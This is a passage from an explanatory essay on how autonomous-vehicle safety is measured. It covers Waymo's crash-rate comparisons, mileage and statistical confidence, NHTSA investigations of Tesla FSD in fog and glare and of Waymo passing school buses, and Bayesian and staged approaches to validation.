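One objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics who say that comparing cars that have expensive sensors with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. Old cars therefore explain little of the difference. But the newest cars still have distracted drivers, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for attentive,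 sober ones. It defends the average as the right comparison for judging the effect of its cars on today's roads.

The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, because its traffic estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, so this omission could bias the comparison for or against Waymo, depending on when its cars drive.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, which errors in total mileage don't affect. It can therefore include every company that reports to NHTSA. The comparison doesn't give crash rates, but if one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of crashes must fall. For example, intersection crashes make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's.

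Infobae reports a different complaint from Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who says such summaries can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. For instance, a crash count doesn't include a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### What the miles show about deaths

At RAND's rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 5.2% chance of having none, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that the fleet is safer. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to separate them. If one of the three or so serious crashes was fatal, the 435-million-mile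 requirement applies. RAND's rate is also a poor benchmark here because it includes rural roads and freeways.

The mileage therefore supports a claim about serious and fatal crashes combined, but not yet about deaths alone. A 95% reduction in the combined category makes fewer deaths likely, but estimating how many fewer requires assuming that Waymo's serious crashes are fatal about as often as those of human drivers.

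### City, weather and software version

All these intervals are calculated on the assumption that future miles come from the same distribution as past ones. The analysis covers five areas, but Clubic reports that Waymo operates in 15 cities. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo says that its data include no significant snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in a snowy city.

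The software changes too. If an update tripled the rate of serious crashes, we would expect 1.7 of them in the next 50 million miles instead of 0.6, with a 19% chance of none. The average over the whole record would barely move, and it would take months to notice the change from serious crashes alone.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must keep watching the road. It relies only on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can blind them. A runtime monitor should therefore recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA began investigating in October 2024 after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian.

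In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its highest level of investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that, in the crashes reviewed, the monitor did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

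On this evidence, both perception and the monitor meant to catch its errors failed. The runway monitors had the same weakness under frosted blur, where a detector and its monitor used the same camera. The fallback was a human driver, who needs a warning early enough to act. Tesla updated the monitor after the fatal crash, but further analysis indicated that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

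The case is still open in the latest reports. iFeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying the news site Electrek, describes 24 requests for information that NHTSA sent on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August. One concerns an internal document about the benefits of radar, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. NHTSA's findings are provisional, since an engineering analysis is the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall.

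Miles driven in clear air, however many, provide no evidence about failures in poor visibility. The crash count is also uncertain, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while children could still be crossing. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and move it.

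By this account, perception worked but prediction and planning failed, so better recognition of buses would not have helped. The feature predated the fault, which appeared only when a different part of the software changed, so the miles driven before August did not reveal it.

Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. It reported twelve citations and no collisions. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall.

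At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students and prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Perception may have contributed, since the car requested help, but the immediate error was the assistant's.

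NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so the August release explains only the behaviour described in the recall.

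### Combining earlier evidence with miles

The zero-failure rule ignores what engineers already know about a new car or software version, usually from simulations, track tests and records of earlier versions. In Bayesian statistics, they would express this knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the miles driven. But few people can honestly specify a complete prior, and when failures are rare the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details.

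Strigini, Zhao and colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The assessor gives only a partial statement of belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

Suppose the assessor with this 80% confidence needs to show a failure rate below one in 100, and no failures occur. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at one in 1,000, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 20% just above one in 100, the unacceptable rate at which a clean record is most likely. After n trials without a failure,

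confidence = 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

The confidence starts at 80% and reaches 95% after 173 trials. The zero-failure rule requires about 300.

In RAND's example, suppose the assessor starts out 80% confident that the fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Reaching 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers then takes about 159 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. With 90% prior confidence it takes 76 million, but with 50% it takes 300 million. The Bayesian requirement can exceed RAND's because RAND's 95% means that a fleet worse than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make the required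 testing feasible if prior confidence is relatively high.

The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it takes the stated 80% as given. If that figure comes from simulations without fog, the final 95% is too high for a foggy city. The formula also assumes that trials are independent. For an assessor who doubts this, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a record with some failures can eventually bring confidence close to 100%. A likely reason is that a perfect record could mean either that failures are rare or that they come in long runs that have not started yet, and an isolated failure is evidence against long runs.

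### Limiting exposure while the evidence accumulates

An operator can expand in stages, keeping the possible harm at each stage in proportion to the evidence so far. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet that has driven n miles without a serious crash should have at most about 3m/n of them on average in the next m miles, at 95% confidence. After 10 million such miles, the bound for another 10 million is three serious crashes. Limiting the next stage to 3.3 million miles would reduce it to one. The calculation applies only if the next miles resemble the earlier ones, so an operator entering a snowy city would have to restart the count with a few cars.

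Stages can also be reversed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) described Waymo cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps. NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones. Both restrictions narrow the operational design domain. School districts in Austin and Atlanta similarly asked Waymo to offer no rides while students are arriving or leaving.

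Re-validation after an update is much quicker for common outcomes than for rare ones. The next table applies the zero-failure rule to the human benchmarks in Waymo's March edition and to RAND's death rate, at Waymo's current pace of almost four million miles a week:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.91 | 0.77 million | Under two days |
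| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million | Over three weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

Even a good version, with injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate, has a 42% chance of at least one in the first 0.77 million miles, and the test would then need more miles. The release behind the school-bus recall was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it. Evidence about deaths will therefore nearly always combine several software versions.

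To find faults before they cause injuries, operators have to track less serious events as well. Waymo identified its first school-bus violation through its own monitoring in September 2025, and its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. It then validated the correction and installed it in stages. Violations continued, which shows that the validation did not cover every way a car could end up passing a bus.

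Mandatory reporting brings in outside investigators. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA heard from Waymo the same day, received the formal report five days later and opened an investigation. Waymo says its car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. Using its own model, it estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the car did detect the child immediately, perception again worked. NHTSA is examining how the car should behave around schools at that time of day, including whether it keeps to the speed limit.

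Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as crash reports. Companies do not have to publish their driverless miles, and IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its miles voluntarily. IIHS president David Harkey says the present reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.
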